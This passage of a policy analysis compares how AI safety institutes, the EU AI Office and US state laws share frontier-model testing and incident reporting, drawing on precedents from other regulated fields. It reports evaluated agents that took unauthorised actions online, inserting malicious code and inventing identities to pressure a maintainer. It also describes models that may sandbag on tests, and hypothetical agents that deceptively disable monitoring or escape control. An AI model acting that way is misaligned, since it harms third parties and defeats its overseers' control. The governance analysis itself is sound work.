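The countries also agreed to share practices, but not results. The statement neither obliges the UK to pass on confidential findings nor gives Germany access to a developer's model. If the UK institute sent the German institute a warning, the German institute would need British consent to forward it to the AI Office, unless the two had settled this in advance. Germany could be a useful channel between the UK institute and the AI Office, but a direct agreement between them would be faster and clearer.

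France and Germany announced a partnership on AI security and development on 17 July, about six weeks before the German institute's launch. According to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026), some projects were already in preparation, and the partnership is meant to complement and deepen EU and UN work. Neither country's institute is a separate legal entity, so joint testing would have to run through their parent bodies, such as the two national cybersecurity agencies. The two countries can pool testers and equipment, but the Commission would still decide whether to act against a model's provider under the AI Act.

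### The Finnish-Norwegian call for an international institution

Finland and Norway want to go beyond cooperation between existing bodies. On 21 September 2026, their leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

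Verification would add most to the present arrangements. The Network helps its members test in comparable ways, but it does not check whether a company or country has kept a promise. An institution that did this would need access to models. The call does not specify who would grant that access, what would happen if a company or government refused, or which levels of capability would trigger a meeting.

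Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and leaders from eight member states, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, were among the 22 leaders who first signed the call. According to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), about 30 countries had joined by early November, and Norway was urging the EU to concentrate on concrete results.

The United States did not sign the call for a global oversight body, as Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. It had already objected in June, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented an American declaration on AI at a summit in Washington and said governments should not see the technology mainly "through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) described the speech as a rejection of any global framework.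 Helberg wanted partnerships between free-market economies instead, with governments treating AI as a source of growth. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

An institution without the United States could still write standards and collect incident reports, but it would struggle to verify much about the most advanced models. Most of their developers are American, and the US government showed in June, with its order on Anthropic's models, that it can cut off foreign access within days. The EU could partly compensate by using its powers over companies that sell in its market. The institution would then get information about models sold in Europe, but not about models that a company keeps for its own use or releases only in the United States.

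The UK was not among the first signatories either, but it signed a milder text seven weeks later. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by Government.nl (2026), was signed by nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Neither the EU nor the United States is among the signatories. The signatories promise to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help, rather than promising an international institution. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

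The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also gave the International Network a role in making results easier to compare. If the UK institute keeps this promise, the AI Office will be able to read British results alongside French, Canadian and Japanese ones without a separate agreement with each country. Sensitive findings, which include most of what an institute learns about weapons and cyberattacks, would stay out of the repository.

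## When parallel institutions help and when they waste effort

A developer that sells an advanced model worldwide may have to deal with the AI Office, several safety institutes and a growing number of American states. A second body can catch a danger that the first one missed, but it can also repeat or contradict the first one's work, or assume that the first one is already handling the problem.

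### Duplication, divergence and gaps

Two bodies duplicate effort when they do the same work and the second adds little to what the authorities know. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and New York's, the RAISE Act, require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This adds little work for a company if it can reuse the same documents, but officials in both states still have to read them.

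Divergence means two bodies treat the same case differently for no useful purpose. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 training operations, while New York's law covers only models above 10^26 (New York State Senate, *§ 1420. Definitions*, 2026). The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally have systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under the New York law, although the model is equally dangerous in both places.

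A gap exists when nobody does a necessary piece of work, or when nobody is required to do it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the UK has no effective system for reporting AI incidents. If a developer refuses to let the UK institute test a model before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only two jurisdictions, New South Wales and India, whose rules include tests of whether people can stop or override a system.

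Fixing one of these failures can cause another. Two institutes that divide up subjects to avoid duplication may both miss a danger that falls between their subjects. If they adopt a common method to avoid divergence, they may both make the same mistake.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two institutes each have a 0.6 probability of detecting a dangerous capability in a model that has one, and their errors are independent. Each misses the capability with probability 0.4, so both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and at least one detects it with probability 0.84.

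If both institutes use the same flawed test, the second will usually miss whatever the first missed, and the probability of detection stays near 0.6. Most real pairs of tests fall between these cases. If r is the correlation between the two results, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the probability that at least one institute detects the capability is 0.84 − 0.24r. At r = 0.5 it is 0.72, so the second test adds half as much as an independent one would.

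Adding a second institute also makes a false alarm more likely. If two institutes each have a 0.1 probability of raising an alarm about a harmless model, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one raises an alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

An authority also needs to know how to interpret the two institutes' results together. Suppose both institutes independently test 1,000 models, 100 of which have the dangerous capability.

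| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Only one raises an alarm | 48 | 162 | 23% |
| Neither raises an alarm | 16 | 729 | 2% |

With a single institute, an alarm would mean a 40% chance that the model was dangerous (60 correct alarms and 90 false ones). The second test raises that chance to 80% if it also sets off an alarm and lowers it to 23% if it doesn't, which could change a regulator's decision.

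### When a second test is worth its cost

In this example, a second independent test raises the chance of catching a dangerous model by 0.24. Since only one model in ten is dangerous, the average gain per model is 0.024 times the harm that detection would prevent. If the authorities act on any alarm, the second test also adds a 0.09 chance of a false alarm for each model that is not dangerous, or 0.081 averaged over all models. The second test is therefore worth running if the preventable harm is greater than about 42 times the cost of the test plus 3.4 times the cost of a false alarm. That condition could easily hold for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but probably not for a test for rude replies.

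A third independent institute would raise detection from 0.84 to about 0.94, a much smaller gain. Araujo and colleagues thought it plausible that more institutes doing the same general evaluations would bring diminishing returns, but they also noted that redundant institutions can provide additional lines of defence. Both points fit the arithmetic if the additional tests are independent.

Testing AI agents can itself be dangerous. Wählisch describes how agents that the UK institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet in July 2026. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. The institute's own staff discovered and disclosed the behaviour. Each new institute that runs such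 tests needs its own containment and creates another opportunity for an accident.

Repeating an identical test can still be worthwhile when there is doubt about how well the first institute ran it, but a repeat cannot reveal a flaw in the test itself.

### Why identical methods can lose information

There is a good case for some harmonisation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that without standard evaluation methods, it is hard for others to verify or reproduce results, or to compare the safety of different models. Common methods could also let a developer prepare a model once for several testers.

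Under full harmonisation, every institute uses the same tasks, prompts, tools and grading, so r moves towards 1. If they all adopted a test environment with faults like those in the International Network's joint hacking tests, they would all underestimate the same models. They would also almost always agree, which would look reassuring but give an authority very little information. A developer could also tune its model to the shared test.

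Different methods do not guarantee independent results. Two institutes can make the same error if the developer gave both the same restricted version of a model, or if the model recognised both tests and deliberately performed worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information.

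It therefore makes sense for institutes to standardise how they define a capability, identify the model version and document their work, while keeping some of their own tasks and techniques. Their results would be comparable, and they would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Repeated demands on the same company teams

The evidence for this burden is mostly argument. The 2025 policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that companies will not want to arrange access in many different ways, supply the same information repeatedly or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, similarly complained about companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute.

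Companies' complaint that repeated testing is burdensome is plausible, although they have an interest in making it and nobody appears to have published figures on the staff hours or delays involved. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts, so each new tester may mean another negotiation. The engineers who can answer a tester's questions about a model's safeguards are probably also the ones who would have to repair them.

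The number of testers is likely to grow. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, survey the American laws and bills:

- Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.
- A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.
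- California will designate qualified verification organisations but does not oblige developers to use them.

Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding about one version of a model should not automatically carry over to the next. That is sound, since an update can change what a model does, but it multiplies the work when several bodies each want to test every version.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories need not repeat earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate, and they recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient. Joint testing by governments could also reduce duplicated work, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise by the International Network after the one in July 2025.

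### Competition for evaluators

There is better evidence on staff, because public bodies publish their pay scales. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base pay for senior technical roles:

| Employer | Base pay per year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

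The lowest UK pay figure is higher than the highest AI Office figure, so evaluators have a financial reason to choose London. The UK institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office's plans for obtaining computing power remain unclear. Access to computing power may matter as much as pay to people who want to run large experiments.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned about this competition in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They described the market for world-class specialists interested in government work as extremely tight. The UK institute had used its own headhunters, higher pay and faster recruitment to hire people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The experts wrote that much of this talent would go to bodies such as the UK institute unless the Commission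 changed its procedures. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 people, but it had about 40 by mid-2026.

Pay scales and a warning from experts show that AI Office staff have an incentive to move to the institute in London, but not how many have done so. The pay gap between either body and AI companies is also much wider than the gap between the two bodies. A new institute may take staff from an existing one in its first years, but it can also train people who would otherwise never have entered the field.

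### Conflicting verdicts

Wählisch warns that without a clear division of labour, Germany could end up with competing assessments. No two government institutes are publicly known to have reached opposite conclusions about the same model, so this problem is hypothetical for now.

The lack of known conflicts is weak evidence that institutes agree. In the illustration above, two competent and independent institutes would disagree about 210 models out of 1,000. Public disagreements may be rare because two institutes seldom test the same model separately and both publish their results.

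Conflicting test results from two institutes do the most damage when people can pick the result they prefer, as when a developer quotes the favourable one in its marketing and a critic quotes the other. An authority that knew how both institutes ran their tests could instead respond to the disagreement with a third test, focused on what the first two did differently.

### Companies choosing the friendliest tester

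Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies had a reason to be lenient, and they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. AI companies likewise choose and pay many of their private evaluators.

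The comparison works less well for government institutes, which depend on developers for access but not for fees. Wählisch notes that an institute could risk losing a company's cooperation in future if it criticises the company too forcefully, and that companies can cite government tests in their own reports without necessarily disclosing the results.

Some signs suggest that developers prefer certain institutes. Clegg named the American institute as Meta's main partner, while other leading developers preferred the British one. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies. None of this shows that an institute softened a finding to keep its access. A company may also prefer a tester for good reasons, such as its skill and its ability to keep secrets.

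The danger is smaller with the AI Office, because developers cannot choose another regulator for their general-purpose models.

### Each body waiting for another to act

Araujo and colleagues feared that institutes that duplicated the work of existing organisations could cause a "diffusion of responsibility". Wählisch similarly expects confusion over who must respond to a serious threat. Both concerns are theoretical, and no documented case shows an institute or regulator failing to act because it expected another to do so. Such cases would be hard to find because organisations rarely record why they waited.

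The benefit of a second institution could disappear if each waits for the other to act. Suppose, as another invented example, that a single body would act on a serious warning with probability 0.8, but that once a second body exists, each relies partly on the other and acts with probability only 0.5. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 0.75, slightly lower than with one body.

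### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Incident reporting can be compared more exactly because the deadlines are written into law. The table covers the duties of a developer whose model is classed as a systemic-risk model in the EU and as a frontier model in California and New York. Its sources are the Code's safety chapter, SB 53's reporting section on the legal site Counsel Stack, and the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026).

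| Rules | Deadline for first report | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | For signatories, alongside Article 55 |
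| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

Both states also require a warning to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The time limits start at different moments. Under the Code, they start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and in California, when it discovers the incident. In New York, they start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

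The definitions differ more than the deadlines. New York counts four things as a "critical safety incident", and California's list is essentially the same:

- tampering with a model's weights, or theft of or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
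- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory to the Code has five days to report it to the AI Office, but the theft alone triggers no incident report in either state. Conversely, a developer that catches its model deceptively disabling a monitoring system before any harm occurs may have to report it to both states, while under the Code this would probably be a "near miss", for which Measure 9.3 sets no deadline.

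### What one incident would require

Suppose a company has signed the Code and sells an agent that runs on its own model. The agent escapes its user's control and breaks into software used by hospitals in France, California and New York. A patient in each place is seriously injured, and others are in immediate danger, but the hospitals can restore their systems. The company learns all this at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 February 2027.

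| Latest date | What the company must send | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February, 9 a.m. | Warning of imminent danger, under both state laws | Police or another suitable authority |
| 4 February, 9 a.m. | New York incident report | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| 6 February | Initial report under the Code | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| 16 February | California incident report | Office of Emergency Services |
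| Every four weeks after the initial EU report | Update, until the incident is resolved | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Final EU report | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |

The state reports are short. Each gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The initial EU report must also cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, and the company's response, among other things. The final EU report adds a root cause analysis.

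A company could draft one set of facts and adapt it for all three authorities, so the extra paperwork is modest compared with the investigation. Meeting the deadlines is harder, because the people trying to stop the agent must also supply facts for three reports in the first five days.

Neither state accepts the EU report as a substitute. Both can designate federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a company can then comply by following those rules, but they cannot do this for foreign law. New York's new office can also add rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so the requirements may diverge further.

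The three authorities might still not share all the information they should. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign regulators. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which could include the AI Office, but it does not have to. If the agent had injured patients only in California, the AI Office might therefore have to rely on the company to tell it that a model sold in Europe had escaped control.

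Neither state's system has much of a track record yet. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under the California law in late January 2026. The first official figures should come from the Office of Emergency Services, which must give the legislature an anonymised summary of reported incidents by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

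## Proposals for dividing the work, and precedents from other fields

Europe could organise the testing of advanced models in at least four ways. They differ in who tests, who decides how to respond to the results, and who pays. Each has a different weakness.

| Design | Who tests | Who decides | Who pays | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single EU agency | The agency's own staff | The agency, or the Commission on its advice | EU budget, or fees from providers | Its powers, because the EU treaties limit its discretion |
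| The AI Office as hub | National institutes, at the AI Office's request | The Commission | EU and national budgets | Staffing, because each institute serves its own government first |
| A network of equals | Every institute | Each authority for itself | Each government | Follow-up, because no member has to act |
| Institutes kept apart from enforcement | A national institute | The Commission and national authorities | National budget | The route from a finding to a decision |

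Governments can mix these designs. Germany, for example, describes its institute as separate from enforcement but staffs it from two enforcement agencies.

### A single EU agency

The best-known proposals for a single body would have it enforce several digital laws, including the AI Act. *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, argued that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. It pointed to American pressure: in August 2025, President Trump had threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA).

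Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and the technology analyst Maria Koomen want a Digital Enforcement Agency. In Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026), Koomen complains that more than 300 EU and national bodies share enforcement of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and that many of them lack the staff, expertise or independence to act consistently.

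In March, Bruegel (2026) examined the three laws separately and reached a narrower conclusion. It recommended an independent agency for the DSA but found that separating enforcement from the Commission may be "currently unsuitable" for the AI Act. *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog* cites the DSA's stable legal framework as one reason the law is ready for such an agency. The AI Act's framework is not stable, since legislators amended it this summer and its high-risk rules do not yet apply.

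Bruegel's plan would put the DSA team and the AI Office, which both now work for the Commission, in different organisations. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, as Uuk noted in October, so ChatGPT falls under both the DSA and the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

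In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024), Novelli, Hacker and colleagues compared three ways to organise the work at EU level: the Commission does all of it, an agency does all of it, or a Commission department works with one or more agencies at arm's length. They preferred the third, a hybrid they thought would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other two.

An EU institute that only tested models would be a more modest project. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for more capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it in *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, an Ethics Advice Mechanism statement of 16 November 2026. The EU evaluation capacity planned for 2027 is the closest thing to a testing-only institute.

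### How much an EU agency may decide

The Meroni doctrine, which limits how much discretion an EU agency can have, comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal at the steelmakers' expense. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, because a court could check their use against objective criteria. It could not delegate a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy, since that would take responsibility away from the institution the treaty had given it to.

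The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. The UK had challenged the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets agency, to ban short selling (bets that a price will fall) in an emergency. Deciding whether markets need such a ban takes judgement, but the Court upheld the power because the law set the conditions for a ban, required ESMA to consult other bodies, and made the measures temporary and subject to court review. The Court also gave weight to the technical expertise the task required.

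However, when the EU's Single Resolution Board draws up a plan to sell or wind down a large failed bank, the Commission must endorse the parts that involve discretion. In a 2024 judgment about the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court held that the plan had binding legal effects only because of that endorsement.

An AI agency could therefore test models and check whether providers had supplied the required documents. It could probably also fine providers that had not, as ESMA already fines credit rating agencies. Decisions that involve a trade-off, such as whether to designate a model below the computation threshold or require a recall, would be harder to transfer. To decide on a recall, the Commission must weigh a possible danger against the loss to every business that uses the model.

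Legislators could set precise conditions on the use of these powers, as they did for ESMA. But such conditions suit dangers that people already understand, and the relevant abilities of AI models change within months. Legislators could instead require the Commission to endorse each major decision, as it does for plans to resolve failing banks. This would be legally safer, but it would restore some of the political influence that supporters of an agency want to remove.

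Giving the work to an existing body would not avoid the problem. The EU has an executive agency that manages funding for health and digital projects, but the 2003 regulation on such agencies bars them from tasks that require discretion in turning political choices into action. The Commission would also keep the power to adjust the computation threshold, because the treaties let legislators delegate that kind of rule-making only to the Commission.

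### The AI Office as hub

In the second design, the AI Office chooses what to test and judges the results, while institutes in Berlin, Paris and elsewhere do much of the testing. It has no well-known advocate, but the law already contains parts of it.

Article 75a(7), which the European Parliament and Council added in the AI Omnibus, allows the AI Office to appoint "experts, investigative teams and auditors" from member states' competent authorities if the authority concerned agrees. The AI Office may also appoint independent external experts and auditors. It must share the information obtained in this way with the member states' relevant competent authorities.

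This power covers only the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1), not general-purpose models. ChatGPT is such a system, both because OpenAI developed it on its own model and because it is designated under the DSA. The AI Office could borrow a national team to check whether ChatGPT meets the Act's transparency rules. To evaluate the underlying model for systemic risk, the Office would have to use Article 92, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts but does not mention national authorities.

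A non-regulatory institute is almost certainly not a competent authority. Article 3 of the Act limits the term "national competent authority" to notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities. Article 75a(7) instead says "the Member State's competent authorities", so a lawyer could argue for a wider meaning. But the same paragraph entitles competent authorities to receive the findings, which makes most sense if those authorities can act on the findings.

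The institute could still take part as an independent external expert, which requires no official status. Its researchers would stay outside the enforcement agencies, but they would be gathering evidence for a possible case. Alternatively, the German Federal Network Agency, a competent authority, could send the same officials who test models for the institute. They would then arrive as an enforcer's staff, which would make the separation Germany has promised hard to explain to a developer.

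Germany could also designate the institute as a market surveillance authority, but that would turn it into a regulator. Article 75a(7) suits Spain's AESIA much better, because once Spain finishes designating the agency, it can lend its inspectors without changing its role.

The law only partly settles who pays for borrowed experts. The AI Office may recover the full cost of its supervision, including staff and equipment, from a company only if the company has not complied. If borrowed experts spend three months on a system and find nothing wrong, the law does not specify whether the EU or their home country pays. An institute that cannot count on being paid has a reason to put its own ministry's requests ahead of the AI Office's.

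Wählisch argues that Germany should decide from the start which evaluations its institute will do and which it will leave to another federal agency or the EU. A hub would need such a decision from every participating country. Otherwise several institutes might offer to test models' cyber skills while none prepared to test their biology skills.

### A network of equal institutes

In a network, such as the International Network, no member gives instructions to another. In November 2024 the European Commission described the network's eventual aim as "complementary testing", which suggests that members would divide the tests among themselves. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

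Equality among members makes it easier to join, because each government keeps full control over its testers and secrets. Members can also keep some work to themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues give the example of exploratory research on future trends.

The same equality means that nobody can assign an unpopular test, settle a dispute over results or require a member to act on a warning. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a letter in which several civil society groups asked EU leaders to support the proposal. The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities but cannot bind them. A body on that model could press members to follow up on a finding but could not force them to.

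### National institutes kept apart from enforcement

The fourth design has the clearest support in Germany, where Bitkom and Pralle et al. both want a boundary between the institute and the enforcers, mainly to keep developers' trust.

Bitkom also wants the federal government to provide at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. The government would release the money in stages, as the institute succeeded in hiring leading specialists. This would prevent the government from spending a large budget on a weak institute, but it could also make it hard for a new institute to get started, because specialists may hesitate to join before the money is secure.

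In Bitkom's plan, the institute would send regular assessments to the chancellery, the National Security Council and the digital, interior and defence ministries, among others. The AI Act gives none of these bodies the power to act against a general-purpose model. Bitkom also wants the institute to gain access to classified information in the medium term, which would help it judge threats to Germany but make some findings harder to share with Brussels.

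Pralle and colleagues point out that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend substantially on what foreign partners are willing to share. A separate institute would therefore be most useful to the AI Office after several years of investment, but the need for testers is already pressing.

### Medicines: national experts and a common decision

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is the closest precedent for a hub. A company can apply to EMA to sell a new medicine throughout the EU, and must do so for some types, such as new cancer drugs. EMA's scientific committee, whose members come from the national agencies, appoints a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur. Their national agencies lead the assessment. The committee then questions the company if necessary and adopts an opinion, and the Commission makes the binding decision. EMA passes part of the company's fee to the national agencies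 that did the work.

This arrangement also fits the Meroni doctrine, because the agency supplies the expertise and the Commission makes the final decision. It has worked fairly quickly in an emergency. In December 2020 the Commission authorised the Covid-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer on the day EMA recommended it, 19 days after the UK granted emergency approval. The EU decision applied in all member states at once.

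Brexit showed the risk of relying heavily on one country's agencies, because other countries had to take over the British agencies' responsibility for more than 370 medicines. An AI hub would probably depend on even fewer institutes, so losing one could remove most of its expertise in a subject.

The analogy fails because AI regulators have less leverage over companies and less time to assess their products. A medicine cannot go on sale without approval, which gives the company a strong reason to pay the fee and deliver its data, but a general-purpose model needs no approval. The usual limit for a medicines assessment has been 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. At the pace the UK institute estimated in February, the cyber capabilities of leading models would nearly triple in that time. A medicine also stays chemically the same after approval, while a provider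 can update a model every few weeks.

### Banking: joint teams with one authority in charge

Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, now more than 110. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and national supervisors, led by an ECB coordinator who is usually not from the bank's home country. The team examines the bank throughout the year and proposes measures. The ECB's Supervisory Board prepares the formal decision, which is adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects. Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through an annual fee.

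This model would give the AI Office continuity, because a joint team already knows the company when a crisis begins, while an expert appointed for one evaluation has to start from nothing. Bad loans at the supervised banks fell from more than 7% of all loans in 2015 to about 2% in 2022, although economic recovery and national measures also contributed. In 2016, however, the European Court of Auditors criticised the ECB for relying heavily on national supervisors for staff, particularly for inspections at the banks.

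*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed something similar for AI, which would put EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. A permanent team could see how a company makes its safety decisions, not only the documents it writes afterwards.

But euro-area banks have offices, licences and capital within reach of their supervisors, while most leading AI laboratories are in the United States. The AI Office may inspect business premises in cases about AI systems, but only within the EU. To inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, it would need the company's consent and perhaps the American government's. The EU treaties also provide a specific legal basis for the ECB's supervisory role, which an AI agency could not use.

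### Data protection: a lead authority and long delays

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives cross-border cases to a lead authority, normally the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot reach agreement, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a binding vote. Each country pays for its own authority, so Irish taxpayers fund much of the supervision of the American technology companies based in Dublin.

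A case against Meta shows that this procedure lets other authorities correct the lead authority, but slowly. Campaigners complained about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The Irish authority, which led the case, accepted Meta's main legal argument in its draft decision and proposed much lower fines than Meta eventually received. Other authorities objected, the Board overruled the Irish position, and Ireland fined the company €390 million at the end of 2022, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

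From 2027, new rules will generally limit cross-border data protection investigations to 15 months, with extensions for the most complex. That would still be slow for a dangerous AI model. The EU avoided the problem for general-purpose models by giving the Commission sole responsibility for them. But a form of lead authority could return if the institute in a developer's home country became the default tester, such as the French institute for Mistral.

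The analogy is weakest when institutes disagree about facts, such as whether a model can break into a power station. A vote cannot settle that question the way it can settle a board's dispute over whether a contract permits a company to use personal data, so a network of institutes needs a way to order another test.

### Aviation: accepting another authority's approval

An aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States has been in force since 2011. When an American manufacturer wants European approval for an aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on much of the work of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and concentrates on selected points instead of repeating the whole certification. Each agency still issues its own approval, and the manufacturer pays fees for the work. For most aircraft, this avoids years of duplicate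 testing without obvious harm.

Such reliance failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become. EASA had accepted the American certification, so both regulators' approvals depended heavily on Boeing's account of its own design.

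EASA suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights a day before the FAA did. It then did its own review, including test flights, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. The EU-US aviation safety agreement survived because EASA had kept the staff and the legal power to stop relying on the FAA.

If the AI Office accepted a foreign institute's results, and the institute had tested only the version of the model that the developer supplied, the Office could be in EASA's earlier position. It would therefore need to know which of the institute's conclusions rely on the developer's unverified claims, and have enough testers of its own to re-examine those conclusions.

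Aviation also has a much longer record of accidents and near misses to learn from. Its regulators agree that, in an acceptable design, a failure that would probably destroy a large aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

### The missing yardstick

Advanced AI has no agreed measure comparable to those used in banking and medicine. Banks must hold core capital worth at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets, and a medicine's main trials normally measure an outcome that the company fixed in advance. Supervisors in these fields still make mistakes, but two supervisors can usually tell whether they are measuring the same thing.

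The institutes' own agreements are more general. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the International Network's list from February left open how to extend evaluation from models to whole systems and what information to share. Martino Lena argues that providers largely decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

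This affects all four designs, because a tester who chooses the tasks, the prompts and the stopping point has already made part of the decision. In a hub design, the AI Office could not rely on a test ordered from Berlin without first agreeing the method, or at least understanding it well enough to defend it in court. An EU agency's evaluation would involve more discretion than a laboratory measurement, which matters under the Meroni doctrine. Even a purely scientific national institute would influence policy whenever it called a model safe enough.

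The AI Office could share some tasks sooner than others. The civil society letter that Uuk describes calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations about, for example, computation and evaluation results. An institute can compare a declared amount of training computation with a company's records, or rerun a provider's published test under the same conditions. For these jobs, the AI Office could use outside testers much as EMA uses national agencies. Whether a model's safeguards would withstand a determined attacker is less settled, so the AI Office has more reason there to commission several different tests and judge the methods itself.
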